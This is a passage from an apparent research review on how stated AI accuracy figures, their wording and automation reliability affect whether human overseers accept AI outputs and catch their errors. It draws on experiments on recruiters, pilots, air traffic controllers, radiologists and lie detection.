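After the first twenty dates, a screen showed participants their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. They received no feedback on individual predictions. Over the next twenty dates, the effect of the stated accuracy on switching fell from 0.061 to 0.014. Only five pairs of groups still differed significantly, and in four of those, one group had read a stated accuracy of 60% and the other had read 90% or 95%.

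It's unclear whether twenty cases should have mattered so much. Suppose someone knew that a model had been right in 475 of 500 test cases (95%), then saw it get 16 of 20 right. Its combined record would be 491 out of 520, or 94%. A model that scored 60% on the test would have a combined record of 61%. If the new cases were like the old ones, the stated figure should have kept nearly all its influence.

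On the other hand, a model that is 95% accurate has only a 1.6% chance of making four or more errors in twenty cases, so someone who had read the 95% figure would have good reason to suspect that these dates were harder than the test data. Also, participants knew only that the data set was "large", so they could not have done the first calculation exactly.

In all ten groups (five accuracy figures, with and without a bonus), people agreed with the model more often after the feedback screen than before it. This included the groups who had read 90% or 95% and had just learned that the model scored 80%, so the feedback did not simply pull people toward the observed accuracy.

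Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. To test the idea, Yin and colleagues looked at people who had read that the model's accuracy was 60% and who had themselves scored above 60% but below 80%. These people already had reason to think they were more accurate than the stated figure, but the screen showed them that they had done worse than the model. Their switch fractions rose by 0.15 in the group without a bonus and 0.11 in the group with one. The analysis was exploratory, and because the screen showed both scores at once, it can't separate the effect of learning about the model from the effect of learning about oneself.

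The second experiment, with 757 people, used stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. On the dates themselves, the model was right 55% of the time for some participants and 100% of the time for others. Before the feedback, people who had read 90% switched more often in both groups. After it, the difference persisted among those who had seen a perfect model but was no longer detectable among those who had seen a model that was right 55% of the time.

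The third experiment tested the effect of observed accuracy directly. Its 1,042 participants read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first twenty dates. Everyone saw the same predictions for the second twenty. People who had seen the model do better switched more often, whichever figure they had read. The stated figure also had an effect at all three levels of observed accuracy, including 55%, where the second experiment had found none.

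Yin and colleagues think the wider gap between the stated figures (50% and 90% instead of 60% and 90%) explains this. It may also matter that a coin toss would score 50% on a yes-or-no question, so stating that figure amounts to calling the model useless. The experiments don't support relying on experience to undo the effect of a misleading figure, at least not after one summary of twenty cases.

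### What people assume when they have no figure

An overseer who isn't told a model's accuracy has to make an assumption about it. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, measured that assumption in an experiment on lie detection. Their 545 participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. For each of five transcripts, participants picked the contestant they believed. They then saw the picks of an AI based on GPT-4 and could switch to them.

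Bhattacharya and colleagues selected the transcripts so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five. Around half of the participants learned how many it had got right. The others learned only that an AI had made guesses. The table shows how often each group switched, as a share of all transcripts, and how accurate its answers were before and after seeing the AI's picks. (Yin and colleagues' switch fractions leave out the cases where the person and the model already agreed, so the two measures are not comparable.)

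| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy stated | Correct before and after, accuracy hidden | Correct before and after, accuracy stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 30%, then 25% | 25%, then 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 40%, then 38% | 42%, then 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 37%, then 48% | 36%, then 46% |

When the accuracy was hidden, people switched about equally often whether the AI was good or bad. In all three groups, they guessed afterward that about three out of five of its picks had been right, on average. A stated accuracy of 60% therefore roughly matched what people already believed, and it made no significant difference to how often they switched. People switched less when the stated accuracy was 20% or 40%, which was lower than they expected.

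Stating the worst AI's accuracy also helped people keep their correct answers. Those who were not told it lost about five percentage points of accuracy, while those who were told lost almost nothing. With the best AI, people gained about ten points whether or not they were told. Comparisons are cleanest within a row of the table, because each row used different transcripts, and people found those in the first row harder even without the AI.

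The figures in this experiment were more informative than any a real overseer is likely to receive, because they described the AI's performance on the same five transcripts the participant saw. Someone who knows that exactly one of the AI's five picks is right has a reason to look for it, so participants who occasionally switched to the 20% AI's pick weren't necessarily being foolish.

In both studies, people who saw no accuracy figure behaved like people who had read a figure of 60% or 70%. If that held for the insurance company's reviewers, telling them that the model was 95% accurate would make them accept more of its decisions, and telling them that it was 50% accurate would make them accept fewer. Leaving the figure out would have about the same effect as stating 60% or 70%, which would suit a model that was about that accurate.

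However, the accuracy people assume probably depends on the task, and it may have risen since these experiments as people have used better models. A manager could ask her reviewers what accuracy they expect before she decides what to tell them, but asking may affect them. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked some small additional groups this question before showing them the AI's picks, and with the worst AI, asking changed how often people switched.

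### The same figure for different advisors and decisions

People who are told an advisor's accuracy are still influenced by their other beliefs about it. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022), participants answered 32 questions of one type, such as which art period a painting came from or which US city a photograph showed. They answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice, and answered again. Everyone read that the advice was 80% accurate. Some read that it came from an AI and others that it came from people, though the advice was the same.

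In each task, participants responded more often to the source that they, on average, thought would do better. Both sources had the same stated accuracy, so a person who took the figure at face value would have treated them alike. For paintings, participants moved the slider after 52% of the AI's suggestions and 46% of the human ones. The differences were similar for photographs of cities and for guessing people's incomes. For recognizing sarcasm in online comments, participants responded to 34% of the AI's suggestions and 40% of the human ones. Once people had decided to use the advice, they used it in much the same way whatever its source.

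Vodrahalli and colleagues also varied the stated accuracy. Using the paintings, they gave two groups the same kind of advice, labeled as 65% accurate for one group (103 people) and 95% accurate for the other (104 people). They compared both with the 147 people from the earlier experiment, whose advice was labeled as 80% accurate. The advice was right about 77% of the time in all three groups.

Vodrahalli and colleagues examined what made people respond to advice within groups told it was 65%, 80% or 95% accurate, but they do not report whether people used the advice more as the stated accuracy rose. In the 65% and 80% groups, people were more likely to respond when a suggestion was confident, meaning that it lay near one end of the scale. In the 95% group, this tendency was weaker and not statistically significant. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that people who already think advice is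 highly accurate give its confidence less weight.

If that is right, a high overall figure could lead overseers to overlook signs that a particular output is doubtful. But the evidence is weak. The coefficient for the advice's confidence was 0.196 in the group that read 65% and 0.088 in the group that read 95%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In addition, the group that read 80% had taken part earlier, so Vodrahalli and colleagues did not assign people to the three labels at random.

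An accuracy figure's effect can also depend on what the decision is for. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, a working paper by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), studies how managers use advice, but the participants were members of the general public. They imagined that they owned a house and estimated its value from photographs, its features and the prices of similar houses. They then received an estimate from either a website's algorithm or an experienced estate agent, and gave a final value. Some also saw the advisor's accuracy rate, which was high but below 100%.

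Half of the participants needed the house's value to decide whether to sell it. The other half had to report the value on a business loan application, where someone else would look at their answer. When people were deciding whether to sell, the accuracy rate increased the weight they gave to advice from both the algorithm and the agent. On the loan application, it increased the weight they gave to the agent's advice but had little or no effect on the weight they gave to the algorithm's.

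Aghazadeh and colleagues expected this. They argue that people who may have to justify an answer examine information more critically and forgive errors less readily in an algorithm than in a person. An accuracy rate below 100% reminds them that the algorithm makes mistakes. There may also be a simpler reason. Among people who saw no accuracy rate, those filling in the loan application already gave the algorithm more weight than those deciding whether to sell, so the figure had less room to increase it. In a follow-up experiment, people whose goal was to be objective favored the algorithm over the agent more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate.

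An insurance reviewer resembles the loan applicant more than the seller, because her employer or a customer may ask her to explain a decision. A high accuracy figure may therefore increase her acceptance less than it did in experiments where people were accountable only to themselves. However, participants in this experiment did not review another party's finished decision, and they only imagined being accountable.

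### Treating stated accuracy like the odds in a gamble

People may also misjudge an accuracy figure even when they believe it. Kamada and colleagues (2026) found that people treated a model's stated accuracy much as they would treat a probability in a gamble, undervaluing high figures and overvaluing low ones.

Psychologists and economists have long seen this pattern in choices between bets. They describe it with a weighting function, which converts the stated probability *p* into the weight that it carries in a person's decision. The best-known version, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, is

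*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The further γ falls below 1, the less people distinguish between moderate probabilities. Kamada and colleagues estimated γ at 0.751, which gives a stated accuracy of 90% a weight of 0.81 and a stated accuracy of 10% a weight of 0.16. Another common function, by Prelec, gives 0.83 and 0.15, so the choice of function makes little difference here. The weight equals the stated figure at about 40%, and nearly every model that a company would deploy is more accurate than that. The main prediction is therefore that overseers will undervalue the figure.

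This matters most for an overseer whose own accuracy is close to the model's. Suppose she is right 85% of the time and the model is right 90% of the time. With nothing else to go on, she should adopt the model's answer whenever they disagree. If she treats the 90% as 81%, she will think she is more accurate than the model and keep her own answers. An overseer who is right 70% of the time would still adopt the model's answer, because 81% is higher than 70%.

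The estimate of γ comes from only 20 participants, so its value is uncertain. They made investment choices, which are more like bets than most review work is. A claims reviewer can open the file and look for mistakes, and she may not think of the model's accuracy as a gamble. Kamada and colleagues' comparison between stated and unstated accuracy also relies on a different study, so differences in the participants or the task might explain the result.

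### Too much influence or too little

One could conclude from these experiments that accuracy figures influence people too much. Yin and colleagues' participants accepted the same predictions more often because they had read a higher accuracy figure, which came from other cases. The predictions were 80% accurate whether the stated figure was 60% or 95%. A company could similarly win more acceptance for its model's outputs by advertising a high test score, even if the outputs are no better than a competitor's.

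One could also conclude that the figures influence people too little. Nearly all of Yin and colleagues' participants were less accurate than the model, so most of them would have scored higher by switching to its answer whenever they disagreed. But no group switched in more than about 60% of disagreements on average, even the people who had read that the model was 95% accurate. In the lie-detection experiment, people who knew that the AI was right in three of five transcripts could have scored 60% by copying it, but they scored 46%. They may not have thought the AI was any better than they were, because they were on average about 60% confident in their own picks, although only 36% of those picks were right.

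These two conclusions are compatible because they use different comparisons. The first compares groups that saw the same outputs, and the second compares each group's behavior with the behavior that would have given it the most correct answers. Acceptance can rise for a reason unrelated to the outputs and still be too low at every stated accuracy.

A rise in acceptance isn't a mistake in itself, either, if people have no better information than the stated figure. In the first example, the figure doesn't fit the cases, and the company can fix that by testing the model on its own claims before it briefs anyone. The second problem would remain even if the figure were exactly right.

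Neither conclusion settles whether stating a high accuracy figure lets more errors through. Suppose a reviewer who is right 60% of the time works with a model that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 yes-or-no cases, they disagree on 44. The model is right in 32 of these, and the reviewer is right in the other 12. In another 8 cases, both give the same wrong answer.

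If she switches in 30% of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, she gets 66 answers right and rejects 8.4 of the model's 20 errors on average, a catch rate of 42%. Suppose a higher stated accuracy leads her to switch in 50% of the disagreements. If she makes the additional switches regardless of who is right, she gets 70 answers right, but her catch rate falls to 30%. If she makes them only when the model is right, she gets about 75 answers right and her catch rate stays at 42%.

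Her switch fraction is 50% in both cases, and Yin and colleagues did not report switches to right and wrong predictions separately. Bhattacharya and colleagues' results on final accuracy come closer, since they show people abandoning correct answers for those of an AI whose weakness they didn't know about. But the highest accuracy they stated was 60%, far below the figures overseers usually hear.

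## Checking whether a high figure makes overseers miss errors

Experiments can test whether a high accuracy figure lets more errors through by separately scoring the cases where the system was wrong. In most of these experiments, the system described more favorably also worked better, so it is hard to separate the effect of the description from the effect of the system.

### Recruiters working with better and worse AI

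In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website. Each screened 44 applicants for a software engineering job and decided whom to invite to an interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right decision in every case. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

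He divided the recruiters at random into four groups of about 45. One group had no AI. The other three each received recommendations from a different AI, which was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The 85% AI was the best of those that about 400 software engineers had built for an earlier study, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones. The near-perfect AI reported the true answer.

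The instructions gave each group its AI's accuracy and some praise. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had performed "very well" but made "a few mistakes for candidates that were close calls". Those with the 75% AI read that it had performed "well" but made "some mistakes" of the same kind. Recruiters then screened four applicants alone and eight with the AI's help, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applicants, on whom recruiters received no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

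The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI. The score out of 10 combines whether a decision was right with how confident the recruiter was in it.

| Group | Recommendations followed | Seconds per applicant | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | n/a | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% AI | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% AI | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
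| Near-perfect AI | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the better of the two imperfect AIs made recruiters less attentive, and that companies may sometimes get better decisions by using a worse AI. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later summary from Harvard's HBS AI Institute, where he works, calls the results "clear and striking".

The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference on the ten-point score was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06), and some of it may reflect confidence. The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger, although recruiters in the two groups opened about the same number of sections of each application.

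Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each applicant as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent one and a half times as long. So the experiment gives better evidence that a mediocre AI increases people's effort than that a good one reduces it.

Recruiters with the AI that was 85% accurate were right 74% of the time. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had always copied it, so on the whole they followed it too little.

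Dell'Acqua does not report catch rates, but for yes-or-no decisions they follow from the other figures:

catch rate = ½ [1 + (final accuracy − share followed) / (1 − AI's accuracy)].

This gives a catch rate of about 52% for the 85% AI and 95% for the 75% AI. The false alarm rates are about 22% and 31%. Recruiters with the 85% AI therefore accepted about 7 wrong recommendations and rejected about 18 correct ones per hundred applicants.

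If these rates are accurate, recruiters with the 75% AI were both more sensitive to errors (a d′ of 2.1 against 0.8) and more willing to object. But the 95% rate is hard to believe for people who got only 72% of cases right on their own, especially if the AI's mistakes were close calls. The two AIs also made mistakes about different applicants, and one AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The longer time per applicant suggests that effort contributed, but it is unclear from the published figures how much of the gap came from effort, sensitivity or the criterion for objecting.

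Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the 75% AI mainly to experienced recruiters. The AI raised correct decisions by 3.1 points among experienced recruiters and by 0.4 points among less experienced ones. Given the standard errors, that difference could be due to chance.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of what recruiters read from the effect of what they experienced. The accuracy figure, the praise, the eight practice cases and the recommendations themselves all differed between the groups. Recruiters can't have learned much from the practice cases, since a 75% AI makes two errors in eight cases on average and an 85% AI makes 1.2. The instructions therefore plausibly caused much of the effect. Testing this would require describing the same AI as 75% accurate to some recruiters and 85% accurate to others.

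### A model of effort

Dell'Acqua's experiment tests a mathematical model in which people choose rationally between following an AI and working out the answer themselves. Each applicant is either good or weak, and the AI gives them a score *s* between 0 and 1. The score has probability density *a s*^(*a*−1) for a good applicant and *a*(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1) for a weak one, where *a* is the AI's precision. At *a* = 1 the score is useless, and as *a* grows it approaches a perfect guide.

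If a share *p* of applicants are good, the probability that an applicant with score *s* is good is

P = *p s*^(*a*−1) / [*p s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)].

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. She can guarantee a correct decision by making an effort that reduces her payoff by *C*, which is less than one half. If she makes no effort, she follows the AI and is wrong with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is smaller. Effort is therefore worthwhile only when the score leaves her in enough doubt, with P between *C* and 1 − *C*.

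A more precise AI gives fewer doubtful scores, so the overseer checks less. Her final decisions are all correct if the AI is useless, because she then checks everything, or if it never errs, but she makes mistakes in between. The table shows how her accuracy changes with the AI's precision when half of the applicants are good.

| AI's accuracy | Catch rate, effort costs 0.1 | Final accuracy, effort costs 0.1 | Catch rate, effort costs 0.3 | Final accuracy, effort costs 0.3 |
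| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 96% | 99.0% | 64% | 91.0% |
| 85% | 89% | 98.4% | 53% | 92.9% |
| 99% | 76% | 99.8% | 40% | 99.4% |

The catch rate falls as the AI improves, whether checking takes little effort or a lot. Final accuracy dips only when checking takes little effort. When it takes a lot, replacing the 75% AI with the 85% AI makes decisions more accurate, so the model does not imply that companies should generally prefer a worse AI.

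The recruiter is better off with the better AI even when her accuracy dips, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses. With the effort of checking set at 0.1, she checks 80% of applicants with the 75% AI and 49% with the 85% AI. Her employer may be worse off, because it bears the consequences of her mistakes but doesn't feel the effort.

Dell'Acqua also uses the model to study people who underrate the AI. This part applies directly to reliability statements because the recruiter decides when to check based on how precise she believes the AI is. Suppose the effort cost is 0.1 and the AI is 75% accurate, but her briefing gave the figure as 85%. She then checks 56% of applicants instead of 80% and catches 81% of the AI's errors instead of 96%. Her final error rate rises from 1% to 4.8%.

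If the briefing describes an AI that is 85% accurate as 75% accurate, the overseer's error rate falls from 1.6% to 0.2%. Dell'Acqua proves that underrating the AI never makes decisions less accurate, but he assumes that effort always produces the right answer. The recruiters in his study were wrong in more than a quarter of cases when they worked alone. Checking more can make such a person's decisions worse, because she will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right.

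### Complacency

Psychologists call it *complacency* when pilots stop watching their instruments closely because an automated system nearly always handles them. They were studying it long before anyone used AI to screen job applicants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) lists three conditions on which most definitions agree: a person is monitoring an automated system, she monitors it less often than she should, and performance suffers as a result.

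The second condition requires a standard for how often the overseer should monitor. Many researchers have set no such standard and have counted any missed or late detection as complacency, much as the usual definition of over-reliance counts every wrong output an overseer accepts.

The most influential experiments are in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored four gauges for malfunctions and corrected them. When the routine missed a malfunction, the person was supposed to notice and press a key.

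*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 people. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The routine caught 14 of them in every block (87.5%) for some participants and 9 (56%) for others, and for the rest it alternated between the two from block to block. All participants read that the routine was not completely reliable, and that they should concentrate on steering and fuel but step in when it missed something. They received no figure for its reliability.

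People whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose automation alternated in reliability. The gap was significant from the second block onward. After the fourth block, the alternating group was catching more than 80% of the failures. When the automation shut down for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

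In the 1992 experiment, participants whose automation stayed at 87.5% reliability and those whose automation stayed at 56% did not differ significantly in how well they monitored it, which surprised Parasuraman and colleagues. Monitoring suffered when reliability never changed, but this work is often cited as showing that people monitor more reliable automation less well. If the groups were of equal size, each had only six people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the reliability level.

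Other work does find that the level of reliability affects error detection. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand.

People in the flight simulator seem to have missed more failures because they put less effort into checking. In their second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the gauges to watch. Participants then detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. They could evidently recognize a failure, but missed it when they had something else to do. Eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues review support this reading, since people who missed failures had spent less time looking at the automated part of the display. Moving that part to the center of the screen did not solve the problem.

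The second experiment is more relevant than the first to a claims reviewer whose only task is checking the model's decisions, but the first is more relevant if she also answers the phone, trains a colleague and has a daily quota.

### When only the description changes

In these experiments, people learned how reliable the automation was mainly by using it. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, changed only what people expected. Participants directed simulated air traffic with automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The automation failed once. The instructions led participants to expect either constant reliability or reliability that varied over time, and the failure came when they expected either high or low reliability.

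Participants were better at detecting the failure when it came at a time when they expected low reliability, and they trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability. The automation worked perfectly for everyone until the failure, so experience with it can't explain the difference. This is the most direct evidence that a description of a system's reliability can by itself change how well people catch its errors.

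However, the experiment can't identify the cause, because a stricter criterion and less frequent monitoring would both produce more misses. Each participant encountered only one failure, so each person's catch rate is either 0 or 1. Participants with automation reported feeling less engaged, but they did not use the attention they saved to do the rest of the task better.

Several older studies seem to suggest the opposite, because they recommend telling operators how reliable a system is. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, which tests a related kind of disclosure on people searching for underwater mines, summarizes these studies as finding that operators form unrealistic expectations of a system when they know nothing about its reliability, and trust and use it more appropriately when they know how reliable it is.

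In one such experiment, 24 people did a simulated combat task with an identification aid whose reliability varied over time. Half of the participants knew how reliable it was. The experimenters measured reliance by the shift in participants' criterion, and those who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their reliance to it more appropriately.

That result is compatible with what Bowden and colleagues found. "More appropriate" reliance here means shifting the criterion in the direction given by the threshold calculation in section 2, which lowers the catch rate when the aid is good. The informed participants used the aid better, but a measure of criterion alone cannot show that they became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

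*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports studies with university students that concern a different kind of information, an explanation of why an aid might err. Students who had seen the aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless they had been given this explanation. The explanation made them rely on the aid more, including when that reliance was unwarranted. So an honest account of a system's weaknesses can increase acceptance, perhaps because people worry less about a mistake they can explain. An insurance company that explains why its model sometimes misreads handwritten forms should not assume that reviewers will then catch more of the model's errors.

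A stated figure can also affect people's estimates of a system's reliability even after long experience with it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which people managed a simulated warehouse. The instructions put the automation's reliability at 60%, 75% or 90%, but it was 75% for everyone. Afterward, people who had read 60% or 75% underestimated the reliability, while those who had read 90% gave more accurate estimates. The overstatement offset a general tendency to underrate imperfect automation.

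That result concerns only what people believed, so it doesn't by itself justify a little exaggeration. People's beliefs may not be a good guide to whether they catch errors. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by a different group, under Merritt, in which changes in people's perception of an aid's reliability did not significantly predict whether they noticed its failures.

### Rejecting wrong advice

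Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, scored responses to wrong advice separately from responses to right advice. Their 193 participants, mostly students, completed 120 missions. In each mission, they saw a program's recommendation and some of the reasoning behind it, then chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. Afterward, they learned whether the recommendation had been right.

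The program was reliable in 65% of missions for half of the participants and in 90% for the others. Neither group received a number. The first group read that the program was "only reasonably reliable" and that errors might be "relatively common". The second read that it was "highly reliable" but "not perfect".

Gegoff and colleagues also varied how much of the program's reasoning people could see. Some participants saw only its final score for each vehicle. Others also saw how it had arrived at the score, including which hazards it had taken into account, so they could detect one kind of error by noticing that a hazard symbol was missing.

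Among people who saw the full reasoning, those with the 65% program rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, and those with the 90% program rejected 65%. Among people who saw less of the reasoning, the program's reliability made no detectable difference, and those with the 90% program rejected 67%. Over all participants, reliability did not significantly affect the share of wrong recommendations rejected (p = 0.11), and its effect did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = 0.12), so the 11-point drop among people who saw the full reasoning is suggestive at best.

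The finding also rests on few errors. A program that is reliable in 90% of 120 missions can give at most 12 wrong recommendations, and this one gave fewer, because in some of its unreliable missions the recommendation was right but the figures behind it were faulty. When Gegoff and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 90 missions that were identical for everyone, they found the same effects or stronger ones, so differences in the missions people saw do not explain the drop.

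People with the 90% program made their correct decisions in 14.3 seconds instead of 17.2. This is consistent with less checking, but Gegoff and colleagues had no record of what participants looked at, and they note that some may have read the reasoning without understanding it. The published rates don't separate sensitivity from criterion either, because accepting a correct recommendation counted as a success only if the participant also judged its supporting figures correctly. As in Dell'Acqua's experiment, the program's description and its actual reliability changed together.

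Showing more of the reasoning helped people accept good advice from the 65% program but did not help them catch the 90% program's errors, perhaps because they did not look at the reasoning.

Excluding participants from the analysis can also hide the people who defer most. Zhang and colleagues asked 36 students to sort shapes into near-circles and ellipses, with an aid that was right 82% of the time in one session and 50% in another. On the difficult shapes, four students were right less than half of the time when the 82% aid was wrong. Zhang and colleagues excluded them, taking this as a sign that they were not engaged in the task. They may have been disengaged, but students who trusted the aid and copied it would have produced the same pattern, and overseers who do that are the ones a company most needs to know about.

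Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability*, show that where a system directs people's attention can strongly affect whether they notice its failures. Their 192 participants directed simulated air traffic with automation that highlighted aircraft in conflict, automation that resolved the conflicts, or both. Each participant saw one failure. When the resolving automation failed, the share of participants who missed the failure was 8 percentage points lower with working highlighting than with no highlighting, and 15 points higher when the highlighting failed too.

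The participants had apparently stopped looking for conflicts that the system had not highlighted. Reduced attention probably caused the loss, though again the criterion is unknown because each person faced only one failure. Many AI products work similarly, for example by marking the passages in a document that need review. Overseers can't use an accuracy figure for the model's decisions to judge how often its highlighting leaves something out.

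### When errors are rare

A better model also makes errors rarer, and rare things are easy to miss. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In the experiment that made it widely known (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted known breast cancer cases into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a set where half of the women had cancer.

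There are two main explanations. One is that people quit early. A searcher who has found nothing in fifty pictures learns that she can answer "nothing there" quickly and still be right, so she stops before she has looked everywhere. The other is that she starts to require stronger evidence before reporting anything, so she looks straight at a suspicious shape and decides it is harmless. A company might reduce early quitting by giving reviewers more time, but extra time helps much less when a reviewer has already seen the evidence and dismissed it.

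False alarms help to tell these apart. In later experiments with simulated baggage X-rays, Wolfe and colleagues found that as weapons became rarer, people missed more of them but raised fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity hardly changed, so much of the effect was a shift in criterion. People also answered "nothing there" faster, but making them slow down did not eliminate the extra misses. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded in 2010 that rarity changes both the criterion and when people stop searching.

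The share of misses that come from hasty responses depends on the task. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and in their fairly simple search this removed most of the effect. Many of those misses must have been hasty responses that people noticed a moment later. In harder searches, such as baggage screening, being able to correct an answer helped much less.

Telling overseers that errors are rare may not have the same effect as their finding few errors. Lau and Huang (2010) concluded that the prevalence effect is determined by past experience, not future prospects. If the same holds for overseers, a high figure would harm error detection less on the first day than a long run of correct outputs does later, and withholding the figure would not prevent that later decline. However, in Bowden and colleagues' air traffic experiment, the instructions alone changed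 how well people detected a failure, which suggests that what overseers are told can also matter. Participants in that experiment monitored a system over time, while Lau and Huang's searched one picture after another, and reviewing a model's decisions involves some of both.

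## Choosing the wording: accuracy, error rate or warning

If the insurance manager decides to tell her reviewers how reliable the model is, she can say that it is 95% accurate or that it is wrong 5% of the time. The two statements contain the same information, but people often respond to them differently. For example, they rate a medical treatment as more effective after reading that it has a 50% success rate than after reading that it has a 50% failure rate. Psychologists call this effect *attribute framing*.

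The manager could also warn her reviewers that AI makes mistakes without giving a figure, or give a separate figure for each kind of mistake. A few experiments have measured how these choices affect whether people catch errors, but most others measured acceptance, trust, or which system people would choose.

### "20% wrong" against "80% correct"

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) compared the two wordings in a simulated medical task. Participants played clinicians checking tissue samples for a made-up disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common color determined the diagnosis. For the first 60 samples, an AI's diagnosis appeared above the picture, so participants saw it before giving their own, as most overseers do.

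The AI misclassified all ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells and classified every other sample correctly, so its error rate was 16.7%. The participants' catch rate is the share of those ten samples that they classified correctly.

The first experiment had 175 students. Before they started, 64 read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read nothing about its accuracy. The "20% wrong" group caught 87% of the errors, compared with 80% for the "80% correct" group and 71% for the uninformed group. All three groups rejected only about 1–2% of the correct recommendations, so neither wording made people noticeably more likely to reject good advice.

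According to Vicente and Matute's abstract, stressing the risk of error reduced people's tendency to follow wrong suggestions more than stressing accuracy did. The statistical tests support a narrower conclusion. The ten misdiagnosed samples were split into two blocks of five, and no two groups differed significantly in the first block. In the second, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer mistakes than the uninformed group (p = 0.022). The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either the "20% wrong" group (p = 0.997) or the uninformed group (p = 0.26).

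The "20% wrong" wording did better than giving no reliability figure, and the "80% correct" wording did not, but that doesn't show that the first wording is better than the second. Based on the published averages and spreads, the advantage of "20% wrong" over "80% correct" was seven percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 19. Error wording may well be better, but this experiment was too small to show it. An experiment would need roughly 310 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of seven points.

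Afterward, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The uninformed group had caught the fewest errors but gave the most accurate average estimate, 22%. People who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%. Evidently, people could estimate the AI's error rate fairly accurately and still miss its errors.

### Effects on acceptance, trust and choice

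*The effect of message framing and timing* (Kim and Song, 2020) describes an experiment in which people solved a problem with an AI's help. Some read that the AI had 80% accuracy, some that it had a 20% error rate, and some read nothing about its performance. People who saw no figure accepted the AI's suggestion more than people who saw either one.

Later papers disagree about whether the two wordings had different effects. Vicente and Matute report no difference in the 2020 experiment or in a 2023 follow-up in which people chose items for surviving in a desert. Hunsicker, König and Langer report in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* that people in the 2020 experiment accepted more after reading the accuracy figure than after reading the error rate.

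Kim and Song's finding that a stated accuracy of 80% lowered acceptance, compared with giving no figure, also differs from the results in section 3. People there who saw no figure behaved like people who had read 60% or 70%, so a figure of 80% should not have lowered acceptance. Kim and Song's participants may have expected more than 80% from an AI in that task, or any figure below 100% may have reminded them that the AI could be wrong.

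Wording also mattered in two other experiments. In 2005, Lacson and colleagues had people look for a target letter among other letters, using an automated aid described as either 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Vicente and Matute report that the wording influenced how people used the aid, but they don't give the direction. Hunsicker and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Septiari and Goedono in which people were more likely to accept a decision aid's recommendations if they read that it was correct in 8 out of 10 cases than if they read that it was incorrect in 2 out of 10.

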